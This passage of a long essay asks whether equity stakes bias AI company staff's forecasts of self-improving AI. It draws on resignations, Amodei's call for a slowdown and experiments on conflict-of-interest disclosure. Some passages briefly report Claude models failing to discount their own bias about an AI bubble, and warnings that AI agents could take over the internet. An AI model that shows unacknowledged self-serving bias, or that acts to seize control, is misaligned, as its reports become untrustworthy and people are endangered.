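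The hardest problem for outsiders is that they can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check but defended the decision, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. He may be right about the danger of helping rivals, but Fore estimates that his shares were worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, which gives him one of the largest financial interests in how investors react to the threshold he is responsible for.

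## What AI company staff have said and done with their stakes

If equity makes staff forecast early dates, people who lose their equity should start to forecast later ones. Suppose a researcher with shares expects AI to do all of AI research by 2028. She leaves, gives up the shares and changes her date to 2030. The change could be due to losing the shares or to news about AI, so she has to be compared with colleagues who stayed and saw the same news. If they moved from 2028 to 2029, at most one year of her two-year change is due to the shares. Even if the shares had biased her, she might keep her 2028 date, because people tend to defend forecasts they have made in public.

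It also helps to ask what a speaker stands to lose by making a statement. Courts sometimes accept a remark as evidence because the speaker had so much to lose by making it. Suppose an outsider thinks an employee is equally likely to believe or not believe a warning about AI. Suppose also that believers issue the warning 20% of the time whether they gain or lose by it, while nonbelievers issue it 15% of the time if they gain and 1% of the time if they lose. After hearing the warning, the outsider should put the chance that it is sincere at 57% if the speaker gains by it and 95% if the speaker loses.

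If a belief lowers the value of someone's shares, a wish for the shares to rise probably didn't produce it, though the belief can be sincere and still wrong. This reasoning applies much more to forecasts of danger than to forecasts of speed, because owning equity gives people a financial reason to believe in fast progress but not in danger. When an employee says that AI will soon improve itself and might then kill everyone, the financial cost of the second forecast is no evidence that money hasn't influenced the first.

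People who resign in public or speak to reporters are also unusual. If a company has 5,000 employees and one in a thousand is frightened enough to quit and say so, the public will hear five warnings, whatever the other 4,995 think. Such cases can refute the claim that equity always silences people or makes them optimistic, but they can't show how much it biases a typical employee.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

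Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and AI governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI's exit papers asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were reportedly worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

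Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. After press reports about the exit terms in May 2024, OpenAI said that it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released former staff from the promise not to criticize the company. His case therefore shows that someone can be willing to lose a fortune to speak freely, but not how losing it would affect their forecasts. OpenAI's value has multiplied since 2024, so if he didn't sell, he may have had more at stake after he left than before.

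His forecasts changed little overall. In a published discussion in November 2023, while still at OpenAI, he gave a median of four years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people can do entirely remotely, which implies 2027. After leaving, he founded a non-profit, the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Later that year he said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and he now expected about 2030.

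By November 2026 Kokotajlo had returned to the earlier date. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed him together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Patel's introduction makes him sound more certain by saying he expects superintelligence the following year.

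Kokotajlo's forecast did not become much later when he left OpenAI. The one clear delay came more than a year afterward, for a reason unconnected with his shares. By then he had a different interest in his forecast, because he was best known for a scenario with a date in its title, and a later forecast would make it look wrong. He moved to 2030 anyway, which is some evidence that he was responding to news about AI.

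Erdil, who then worked at Epoch AI, took part in the same discussion in 2023 and gave a median of 40 years, or about 2063. In 2026 he told Patel his median for full automation was 2040, and put the chance of an explosive acceleration in AI research over the next three years at 10% to 20%. These questions differ somewhat, but Erdil's forecast appears to have moved about two decades earlier, while Kokotajlo's ended up roughly where it started.

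That would be expected if Kokotajlo had simply been less wrong in 2023. Erdil's forecast also became earlier as he moved from a research organisation to an AI company, but AI improved enormously over those three years, which would have moved an unbiased forecaster too. And a Google DeepMind researcher who expects full automation in 2040 is not repeating the industry's most exciting story.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *'I'm just stuck'* that Andrew Ho, another former OpenAI researcher, left after eight months because he thought the leading AI companies were tremendously overvalued, although he still had about $700,000 of OpenAI equity. His case suggests that equity doesn't reliably make people believe in their employer's prospects. But his opinion was about the companies' valuations, and someone could expect rapid progress in AI while doubting that OpenAI will keep the profits.

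### Jacob Coxon

Unlike Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon lost equity by leaving. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months, and staff had to stay for six before any of their stock vested. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years and presumably left with vested shares. Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). He also said the money had barely affected his decision, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

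His resignation is good evidence that he was not exaggerating to make money from Anthropic. It is weaker evidence on whether equity had biased him, because he had published no dated forecast before he left. His own account suggests that his beliefs developed gradually. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he recalled reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school, years before he had any shares in an AI company. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code.

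A former colleague described Coxon as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns, and a friend tried unsuccessfully to persuade him to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous. Coxon worried about superintelligence but assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if they needed one. Meanwhile, AI progressed in mathematics much faster than he had anticipated. He came to expect faster progress while he held OpenAI equity, as the theory of financial bias would predict, but he was also responding to results that anyone could see.

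He moved to Anthropic because it had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, and switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he quit. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. But he said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help staff justify pressing ahead. If he is right, some of his colleagues overestimated how dangerous their rivals were because the company's strategy depended on that danger, which is how one would expect a mission to bias a forecast. This is one former employee's impression after four months.

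At Stanford University in November 2026, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon why he hadn't given up his OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," Coxon replied, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He accepted that giving the shares away would give him the moral high ground, and said he would do it if he thought it would change anything. He hasn't disclosed how many he owns.

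Coxon's shares make him more credible on the danger of AI, although Reich's questions assumed the opposite. Coxon was warning the public about a company he partly owned. Hindustan Times reported that he joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing to demand a ban on self-improving AI. A ban would presumably apply to OpenAI too and could destroy much of the value of his shares, so he had more to lose financially by giving the warning than if he had owned none.

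Reich had a better point about speed. Coxon has said that the companies are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence, and his OpenAI shares may rise if investors believe the company is close to it. Those shares give him a small reason to believe that part of his warning, and losing his Anthropic equity did not remove that reason.

Resigning also gave him a new motive to believe that he was right to leave. His announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, and he became the best-known critic of the companies he had worked for, so changing his mind would be awkward. Yet at Stanford he said that he was not sure he had made the right decision, that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back. Those admissions weaken his standing as a campaigner, so they are good evidence that he says what he thinks.

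### Staff who kept their jobs

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter calling for a government-led slowdown, which Nicholas Joseph also signed. They are harder to dismiss as eccentrics than a few people who resigned. But the signers were self-selected, and even if they had all worked at Anthropic, they would make up only about a fifth of its staff, so the letter does not show what most AI company employees believe.

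Signing also cost them less than it seems. Suppose an Anthropic employee holds an average stake, worth about $44 million at the listing price, and a government-led slowdown would halve its value. If her signature raises the chance of a slowdown by one in 100,000, her expected loss from signing is $220. Joining colleagues in a cause they care about could easily be worth more than that to her. So the letter is weaker evidence against financial motives than the signatories' fortunes suggest.

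The letter shows that many people can own shares in an AI company and still believe that AI is advancing dangerously fast. But its argument depends on progress being fast, which shareholders have a financial reason to believe. A signatory's shares could bias her towards predicting early dates for AI advances, and her company's mission could bias her towards seeing danger, yet she could still be completely sincere.

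Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has also published video testimonies that such fears are sincere. The testimonies are evidence that the speakers are not lying, but they cannot show whether the speakers are biased, because people who have unknowingly persuaded themselves will truthfully say they mean it. Palisade exists to warn people about AI, so its speakers are unlikely to be representative of the industry.

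People with similar jobs give widely different estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70% unless there is stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to Free Press Journal, whereas Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said only that it was more than 10%. Both companies pay staff partly in equity, so equity cannot easily explain the difference. The gap also means that an insider's sincerity is weak evidence about the size of the risk.

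### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei had far more influence than any signatory, and therefore more to lose by calling for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026, about two months before Anthropic's listing, he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet, according to Geek News Central's *They're Building Skynet!! #1879* (2026). He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that governments waive antitrust rules so rivals could agree on safety standards, and that democracies reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, including China's.

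If the essay raised the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point, and a slowdown would halve the value of his roughly $20 billion stake, publishing it cost him an expected $100 million. He has pledged to give away 80% of his equity, so he would bear about $20 million of that himself. The one-point increase and the halving are invented, but they show why a chief executive's statement can cost more than a thousand signatures.

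On the following Monday, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 13% in Tokyo, according to Newstream's *AI elita šlape na brzdu. Trhy znervózněly*. Reporter.gr's *Ακάθεκτο το «τρένο» της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης στη Wall Street* reported that an index of American chip makers fell 5.9% in its worst day since July, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each rose more than 2%. Investors seem to have expected a slowdown to hurt the companies that sell chips more than the companies that buy them.

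The effect of Amodei's essay is hard to separate from that of other events. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call the same weekend, and Altman had just said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, which was itself bad news for SoftBank. Anthropic had no public share price in September, when people were talking of a valuation of up to $2 trillion at its listing. By November the company was aiming for about $1.4 trillion, but technology shares had fallen in the meantime.

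Investors may also have doubted that anyone would slow down. Giuseppe Sette, co-founder of the investment data firm Reflexivity, told reporters that he expected no significant slowdown while China remained in the race, and that any fall in AI shares was a chance to buy. A chief executive risks little by calling for a slowdown that investors do not expect to happen. Two of Amodei's proposals depended on governments acting, so he could make them without committing Anthropic to slow down alone.

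Amodei's essay is still fairly good evidence that he believes AI is dangerous, because an executive who cared only about the listing could have waited two months to publish it. It is much weaker evidence about timing, because investors can also take his warning that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet as a sign that the technology is about to become extremely powerful.

### The argument that warnings advertise the product

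Sceptics argue that these warnings serve the speakers' interests, because saying that a product might destroy humanity makes it sound powerful, which appeals to investors. George Arison, the chief executive of the dating app Grindr, made this argument to the BBC, in a report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Dramatic insider warnings over AI fall flat with some in Silicon Valley*. He said that Anthropic's people might believe their warnings but could also be trying to attract investors, because only a claim to take over every industry could justify such valuations. Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants regulation that would keep out competitors and leave the market to itself and OpenAI.

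Arison also supplied evidence against his own theory. He found the warnings so irresponsible that he told some of his engineers to stop using Anthropic's technology, so the warnings lost Anthropic business. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya complained that talk of doom was slowing AI adoption, and said that the resulting mistrust would benefit big cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Asianet Newsable's *Chamath Palihapitiya Says Frontier AI Labs Created...*. Altman told Fortune that it would be "ill-advised" to list OpenAI in 2026 "given everything happening with safety", so OpenAI's staff will have to wait longer to sell their shares on a public market.

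Even so, Anthropic's listing raised more money than any before it, and the warnings did not put off most large investors. Warnings might attract investors but put off customers, so their net effect could be to raise or lower the share price. It is therefore hard to say whether a given warning was against the speaker's interest, especially when it combines claims about danger and speed. The advertising theory is most convincing when a company's leaders warn about their own unreleased systems before a fundraising round, and least convincing for someone like Coxon, who left before his shares vested and then demanded a ban.

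Bill Gurley, an early investor in Uber, at first suspected that Anthropic issued warnings for appearances and to win favourable regulation. According to NDTV's *"Anthropic Thinks It's Creating A God" Say Veteran Investors*, he decided the warnings were sincere after meeting people whom he described as excited about building a species superior to humans. His fellow investor Jason Calacanis accused them of "delusions of grandeur". If Gurley is right, the companies are not lying, but their beliefs may still be biased. People who enjoy seeing themselves as the creators of a new species have a motive to believe that it will arrive soon, even if they own no shares.

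The sceptics have financial interests too. The investor Brad Gerstner accused Coxon of "ridiculous hyperbole", and Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, reportedly told investors that Coxon's claims were untrue. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies depend on. Gerstner's firm, Altimeter Capital, held stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as well as shares in Nvidia, SpaceX, Meta and Micron, according to Asianet Newsable's *Altimeter Capital Says Anthropic IPO '10-20 Times Oversubscribed,' Bets $5B*. Regulation or a slowdown could reduce the value of almost all of these holdings.

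By the test applied to Coxon, Gerstner's dismissal deserves less weight than a warning from someone who stands to lose by it. He could still be right, and he may have bought the shares because he already thought the fears were exaggerated. He also became more measured after Amodei's essay, calling the proposal an important step forward in balancing speed and safety. In November his firm asked for $5 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing, its largest request ever. That is strong evidence that he believes in the company's growth but little evidence about the danger, since an investor could expect to make a great deal of money from Anthropic and still be wrong to think its technology is safe.

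## Trials of disclosure

When Jacob Coxon admitted at Stanford that he still owned OpenAI shares, he did what regulators and professional bodies usually ask of people with a conflict of interest. Disclosure is mainly meant to let the audience allow for the speaker's likely bias. Cain argues in his doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, that this works only if the audience can judge how far the conflict has influenced the speaker, can correct for that influence, and corrects for any damage the disclosure itself does.

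Disclosure could also discourage people from having conflicts at all. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that advisers who want people to value their advice have a reason to avoid conflicts they would have to declare. Experiments support this effect better than the first.

### Coins in a jar

The best-known experiment, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and did not know the range. Each estimator received one adviser's written suggestion, then guessed the jar's value and could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

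Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. Half of the estimators with these conflicted advisers received no warning. The rest saw a note in large bold type, just below the adviser's suggestion, saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed. Advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare each adviser's suggestion with what the adviser believed.

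| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, hidden | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | $18.16 | $18.16 | $18.16 |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Distance between guess and suggestion | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
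| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

After a disclosure, estimators moved about $2.50 further away from the advice, which was too little to offset the extra $4 of exaggeration in it. Even the $2.50 could be due to chance (p = 0.11). With disclosure, estimators made errors 30% larger and earned about a fifth less than without it.

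Disclosure made the estimators less accurate, even though the average guess in the disclosure group was almost exactly right. Large errors in both directions can cancel out in an average, and the guesses were more spread out after disclosure. The students also tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Disclosure still reduced accuracy when the researchers corrected for this by treating the honest advisers' average private estimate as the true value.

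Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser inflates his claim because he expects the audience to discount it. If he wants the audience to guess $20 and expects them to take off $4, he suggests $24. The other is moral licensing, in which people feel freer to act on an interest after doing something creditable, such as disclosing that interest. An adviser who would normally feel guilty about misleading a stranger may consider it fair once the stranger has been warned.

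Most of the conflicted advisers' bias in this experiment was deliberate. After disclosure, they suggested values about $7 higher than their private estimates. Those estimates were a little more than $1 higher than the other advisers', perhaps because the conflicted advisers had persuaded themselves, but this difference could easily be chance. An AI researcher who sincerely expects full automation of AI research by 2028, by contrast, is already reporting what he believes. Moral licensing could still affect him if declaring his shares made him feel he had dealt with the problem and could stop checking his reasoning, but the experiment did not test this.

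### House prices and second opinions

In the coin experiment, the estimators knew too little to correct the advice sensibly. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) therefore used house prices in Pittsburgh, which people know more about. According to Cain, 261 people took part. Estimators received a photograph, a map and basic details of each house, while advisers also saw its tax valuation and recent sale prices nearby. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, so an adviser who exaggerated could lose the estimator's trust.

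Honest advisers suggested prices of about $204,000 on average, advisers with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and advisers who had to declare their conflict by hand about $255,000. This time disclosure clearly led estimators to discount the advice more, by about $14,000, but it also raised the advice by about $19,000. Estimators earned 87 cents a round after disclosure, compared with $1.37 when the conflict was hidden. The advisers' private estimates were nearly the same in every group, so the conflicted advisers again knew they were exaggerating.

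Two smaller studies examined the explanations. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, many advisers who changed their advice because of disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group, who expected people to ignore obviously inflated advice, exaggerated less. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger, as participants considered misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

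Another study in the 2011 article tested whether a second opinion helps. People who received advice from one conflicted adviser took it almost at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict, but only if they knew that this adviser was unbiased, knew about the other's conflict, could see that the conflicted advice was biased, and received both opinions together. These conditions seldom hold for forecasts of self-improving AI. Academics who might offer a second opinion have interests of their own, nobody can tell from the date alone that a forecast of 2028 is biased, and someone who hears an AI executive's forecast on television may never hear anyone else's.

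### Distrusting advice and following it anyway

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public at a truck in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice games with different prizes. Game A was much better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. But most advisers could win a prize only if the chooser picked game B.

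When a conflicted adviser recommended game B, 53% of choosers followed the advice if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who were told trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing. Sah and colleagues suggest that a disclosure can sound like a request for help, and they compare these choosers to people who would cross the street to avoid a beggar but may still give him money when he asks.

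The pressure persisted when the prizes were larger. In a second experiment, with a top prize of a $50 voucher, 36% of choosers followed the bad advice when the conflict was not disclosed, and 82% did when it was. In a third, the researchers told some choosers about the conflict privately, without the adviser knowing. Only 52% of these choosers followed the bad advice, compared with 84% of those whose adviser told them in person. Letting choosers decide in private or change their minds later also helped.

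In the same experiments, advisers who had disclosed their conflict considered their advice more honest than advisers who had hidden it considered theirs. Advisers who won a turn at the dice could choose either game for themselves. In the first experiment, 62% of those who had disclosed took the better game, compared with 33% of those who had not. Perhaps those who had not disclosed took the worse game to convince themselves that they had given good advice, while those who had disclosed no longer needed to. If so, disclosure may make people more selfish but less self-deceived. However, this comparison covers only 50 advisers, and in the second experiment the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

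*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments in which people worried that rejecting an adviser's advice after he disclosed a conflict of interest would seem to accuse him of corruption. This happened with non-financial as well as financial conflicts, so declaring loyalty to a mission could have the same effect as declaring shares.

### Expert readers

The choosers and estimators were students and members of the public, and experts might handle disclosures better. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested this at a medical journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Between 2014 and 2018, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts, and the researchers randomized which reviewers saw the authors' conflict of interest declarations.

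The declarations had no detectable effect. The average quality rating was 2.74 from reviewers who saw them and 2.70 from those who did not. For manuscripts whose authors had conflicts, the reviewers who saw the declarations gave, if anything, slightly higher ratings (2.96, compared with 2.85). The two groups' ratings on seven other measures of quality were also similar. Yet the reviewers said that conflicts of interest mattered and believed that the declarations affected their judgement.

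*Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019), a UCSF article from one researcher's own university, gives one possible explanation, which is that reviewers had no guidance on how a conflict should change their ratings. Or they may have been right not to change them, since they could read the methods and results, and a well-designed trial does not become worse because a drug company paid for it. Readers of an AI forecast can check less because much of the evidence is inside the company.

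In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that a blogger who disclosed a conflict could seem more expert and so persuade readers more. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. For AI company staff, the inference that disclosure signals expertise is partly correct. Someone who says that she owns shares in Anthropic because she works there has probably seen systems that the audience has not, so her disclosure gives people reasons to trust her both more and less.

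### When people can turn the conflict down

The evidence for disclosure is more favourable when advisers can choose whether to have a conflict of interest. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), people estimated how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in, and earned $5 if they were within ten of the correct number. They saw only nine of the dots, while their advisers knew the correct number. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the estimate was too high, and disclosure backfired as it had with the coins. The advice was 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 too high without it.

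In the second experiment, the advisers could choose to receive $5 if the estimate was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The $10 option created a conflict of interest, and 63% chose it when their choice would stay secret, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, advice was 8 dots too high on average instead of 62, and the share of people who estimated correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned the conflict down gave ethical reasons, and they earned less than those who accepted it.

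A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could decide whether to disclose. The conflict was accepted by 39% of advisers when it was secret, 16% when they had to disclose it and about 24% when disclosure was voluntary. In the voluntary group, every adviser who refused the conflict chose to say so. Disclosure reduced the number of conflicted advisers, but those who accepted the conflict gave advice that was about 145 dots too high whether or not they had to disclose it.

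Doctors can refuse money from drug companies, and laws requiring disclosure of these payments have had mixed results. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), Guo and Sriram found that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. But a 2012 federal law hardly changed average payments, and companies began to pay more money to fewer doctors. Chen and colleagues found that in states that published the payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less, while those who had accepted more than $100 received more. This may be because only the larger payments were worth the embarrassment of disclosure.

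Laboratory studies have also found that disclosure works better when people can punish biased advisers or learn from many rounds of feedback. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that many of the favourable experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This objection is especially serious for AI forecasts, because an audience has no obvious reason to punish an executive who believes what he says. The audience will also get no feedback on a forecast for 2032 until then.

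AI company staff could avoid the conflict only by refusing equity or the job. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers gave up a chance of $10, whereas many AI company staff would have to give up millions of dollars. Staff would also not be embarrassed to declare shares when all their colleagues own them. Disclosure is more likely to discourage people outside the companies, such as a professor deciding whether to accept shares for advising one. The second experiment is somewhat reassuring, because advisers who had chosen the conflict did not exaggerate more when they disclosed it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing may be weaker in people who accept a conflict voluntarily, as staff who choose to join an AI company do.

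### Why sincere bias is hard to declare

Suppose an insider tells a reader that there is a 40% chance that AI will do all AI research by 2028, and discloses that she owns shares in an AI company. The reader thinks it equally likely that her stake left her forecast unchanged or raised it by 20 percentage points. Without the stake, she would therefore have forecast either 40% or 20%.

| Points the reader deducts | Reader's forecast | Error if the stake added 0 | Error if the stake added 20 | Average error |
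|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 35% | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 30% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20% | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The average error is 10 points whatever the reader deducts. Deducting 10 points still helps, because it rules out the worst error of 20 and halves the average squared error from 200 to 100. But to choose that deduction, the reader has to know that the bias is between 0 and 20 points, which he cannot learn from the insider's declaration. If her stake could have added at most 5 points to her forecast, deducting 10 would leave him further from the right answer than accepting it.

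An insider who admits to having lied about her forecast could help a listener correct it more than a sincerely biased insider could. If she privately believed 20% and added 20 points to impress investors, she could say so, and the listener could subtract the 20 points. A sincerely biased insider can't say how much her stake added to her estimate, because if she knew, she would already have removed it or would no longer be sincere.

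An Anthropic employee's declaration that she owns equity may not give readers new information. Readers who know where she works can guess this and may already have discounted what she says. Asking ten of her colleagues would not help much either, because they own shares too and may all err in the same direction.

Sincerity can also mislead the reader. Cain argues that most people see conflicts of interest as a problem of corruption, in which professionals knowingly mislead others, but that bias is more often unintentional. A reader who expects deliberate deception may therefore see no need to discount what a plainly sincere insider says. The insider may not discount her own claims either, because she finds no intention to deceive in herself, and she may disclose her shares only as a formality. Claude models did much the same when Betley and colleagues asked them about the AI bubble.

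### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus contains more than 90 pages of risk factors, which according to Hindustan Times include catastrophic harm to humanity. Investors can also see from it roughly how much the staff as a whole stand to gain, but the size of a stake doesn't show how much it has affected the staff's forecasts, including those of self-improvement on which the business plan reportedly depends.

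Long lists of warnings may have little effect on readers. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, he and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. They told some students whether the source of the figure was trying to make them answer too high or too low. Others received a vague warning, modelled on company disclosures, that the source might have been trying to influence them one way or another. The misleading figures strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a detectable difference.

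Investors in Anthropic had far more reason to think carefully than students answering quiz questions. Cain expects disclosure to help institutional investors more than ordinary people, since institutions buy shares repeatedly and can learn how much to discount. Altimeter Capital said investors had ordered 10 to 20 times as many shares as were on sale, so the warnings did not put many of them off. Those investors may have ignored the risk factors, or read them and decided that $83 was still a good price.

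The risk factors could also have a licensing effect. An executive who has signed 90 pages of warnings might feel freer to talk up the company's progress in interviews, since investors already know the dangers. No study has tested this with prospectuses. The law discourages exaggeration, because shareholders can sue over false statements in a prospectus, and similar sanctions made disclosure work better in the laboratory. But the threat of a lawsuit mainly deters statements that a company knows, or should know, to be false. A sincere forecast that AI will soon improve itself is much harder to challenge in court.

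### Holden Karnofsky's meetings

Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic, is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. He routinely opens meetings by stating his conflict of interest. The advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's study could refuse their conflict, but Karnofsky can't reasonably be expected to leave his wife to avoid his, so disclosure is one of his few options.

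Announcing the conflict at the start lets everyone hear it before they hear his opinions, and they need not wonder whether it is rude to bring it up. People who meet him regularly can also learn how his views compare with those of others. But in the experiments with dice, this kind of disclosure, made in person to the people who have to respond to it, produced the most pressure. A junior official who disagrees with him about the pace of AI may be reluctant to say so, because it could sound like an accusation that his marriage or his money has affected his judgement.

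The experiments suggest some easy improvements. The organiser could disclose the conflict in the invitation, and the group could decide after he has left the room or a few days later. In the dice experiments, similar changes made people less likely to follow bad advice. These changes would reduce the pressure on his colleagues, but they would not reveal how biased his forecasts are, and he could not say either.

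### Papers on self-improvement

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials in medicine, recommends that every author declare conflicts of interest, including shares and options, and any steps taken to stop them from influencing the work. It defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, and says that having one is not a sign of wrongdoing. That definition covers sincere bias, because an author can be at risk of bias without being dishonest.

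The guideline does not apply to the essays and reports that AI companies publish about their own progress. Readers of Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's essay on self-improvement could see that both worked at Anthropic, but an employer's name is a poor guide to the size of an author's stake. A recent hire may own shares that have not vested, while Clark, as a co-founder, has one of the largest stakes in the company. A medical-style declaration would state roughly how much each author held, how much of it they could sell and when, and how much they had pledged to charity. It would also list any safeguards, such as having someone without shares choose the measurements.

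John and colleagues' trial suggests that most readers would make little use of these details, but researchers who study bias could use them. If hundreds of authors declared their stakes and published dated forecasts, a researcher could check whether people with larger holdings predicted earlier dates than colleagues of similar seniority who did similar work. This comparison could not prove that the holdings caused the difference, since the most optimistic employees may have asked for more of their pay in shares. But it would give an estimate of how large the bias might be. Without one, a reader who learns that an author owns equity can only guess how much to discount the author's claims.

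## Trials of self-awareness, and procedures that do not depend on it

When an AI researcher discloses his shares, readers still have to guess how much the shares have influenced him. He may seem better able to tell than they are, because he can observe his own thinking.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed how his new job might bias him. He had led a research team on AI at Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic had hired him to help write the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. He worried that the company might be an echo chamber and that equity could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt its business. He planned to keep talking to people with other views and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value. He accepted that some risk would remain.

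In the discussion under the post, Adam Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl had argued in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) that the people who judge whether AI systems are safe should not lose a fortune if they say no.

Another Anthropic employee replied that his own equity hardly affected his decisions. He did not notice his shares influencing him when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. He had found it easy to pledge half of them to charity, and he thought that someone motivated by money would put more effort into saving tax than he did. His colleagues' pledges also gave him a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed, and giving up his own shares would hardly change that. He thought that his social surroundings, his secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being in the know distorted his judgement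 far more than equity did.

A reader objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing an influence is weak evidence that there is none. The employee agreed that outsiders could reasonably doubt him but still thought he was right about himself. Someone else granted that colleagues' beliefs might distort judgement more than equity does, but concluded that staff should both refuse equity and plan how to resist their colleagues' influence.

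Carlsmith conceded that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing equity would remove much of it. He weighed this against his reasons to accept, including donations, help for his family and the freedom to fund his own projects, and acknowledged that not all of them were altruistic. He was also unsure what the general rule should be, because if safety staff gave up their equity without compensation, their jobs would pay much less than jobs making AI more capable, and some good researchers would choose the better-paid work. He decided to accept the equity and the conflict for now, keep discussing it with colleagues and friends, and give up the shares later if his role or the situation changed.

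Carlsmith's plan depends on whether he can tell when that time has come. By then he may have owned the shares for years, among colleagues who own them too, and owning them could affect his judgement about whether to keep them.

The employee's argument has a similar difficulty, because the effects of equity and social surroundings are hard to separate at a company where almost everyone owns shares. A researcher with no equity could pick up a forecast that was too early from colleagues whose equity had biased them. One person's refusal of equity would then be less useful, as the employee said, but equity would also do more harm than he could detect by examining himself.

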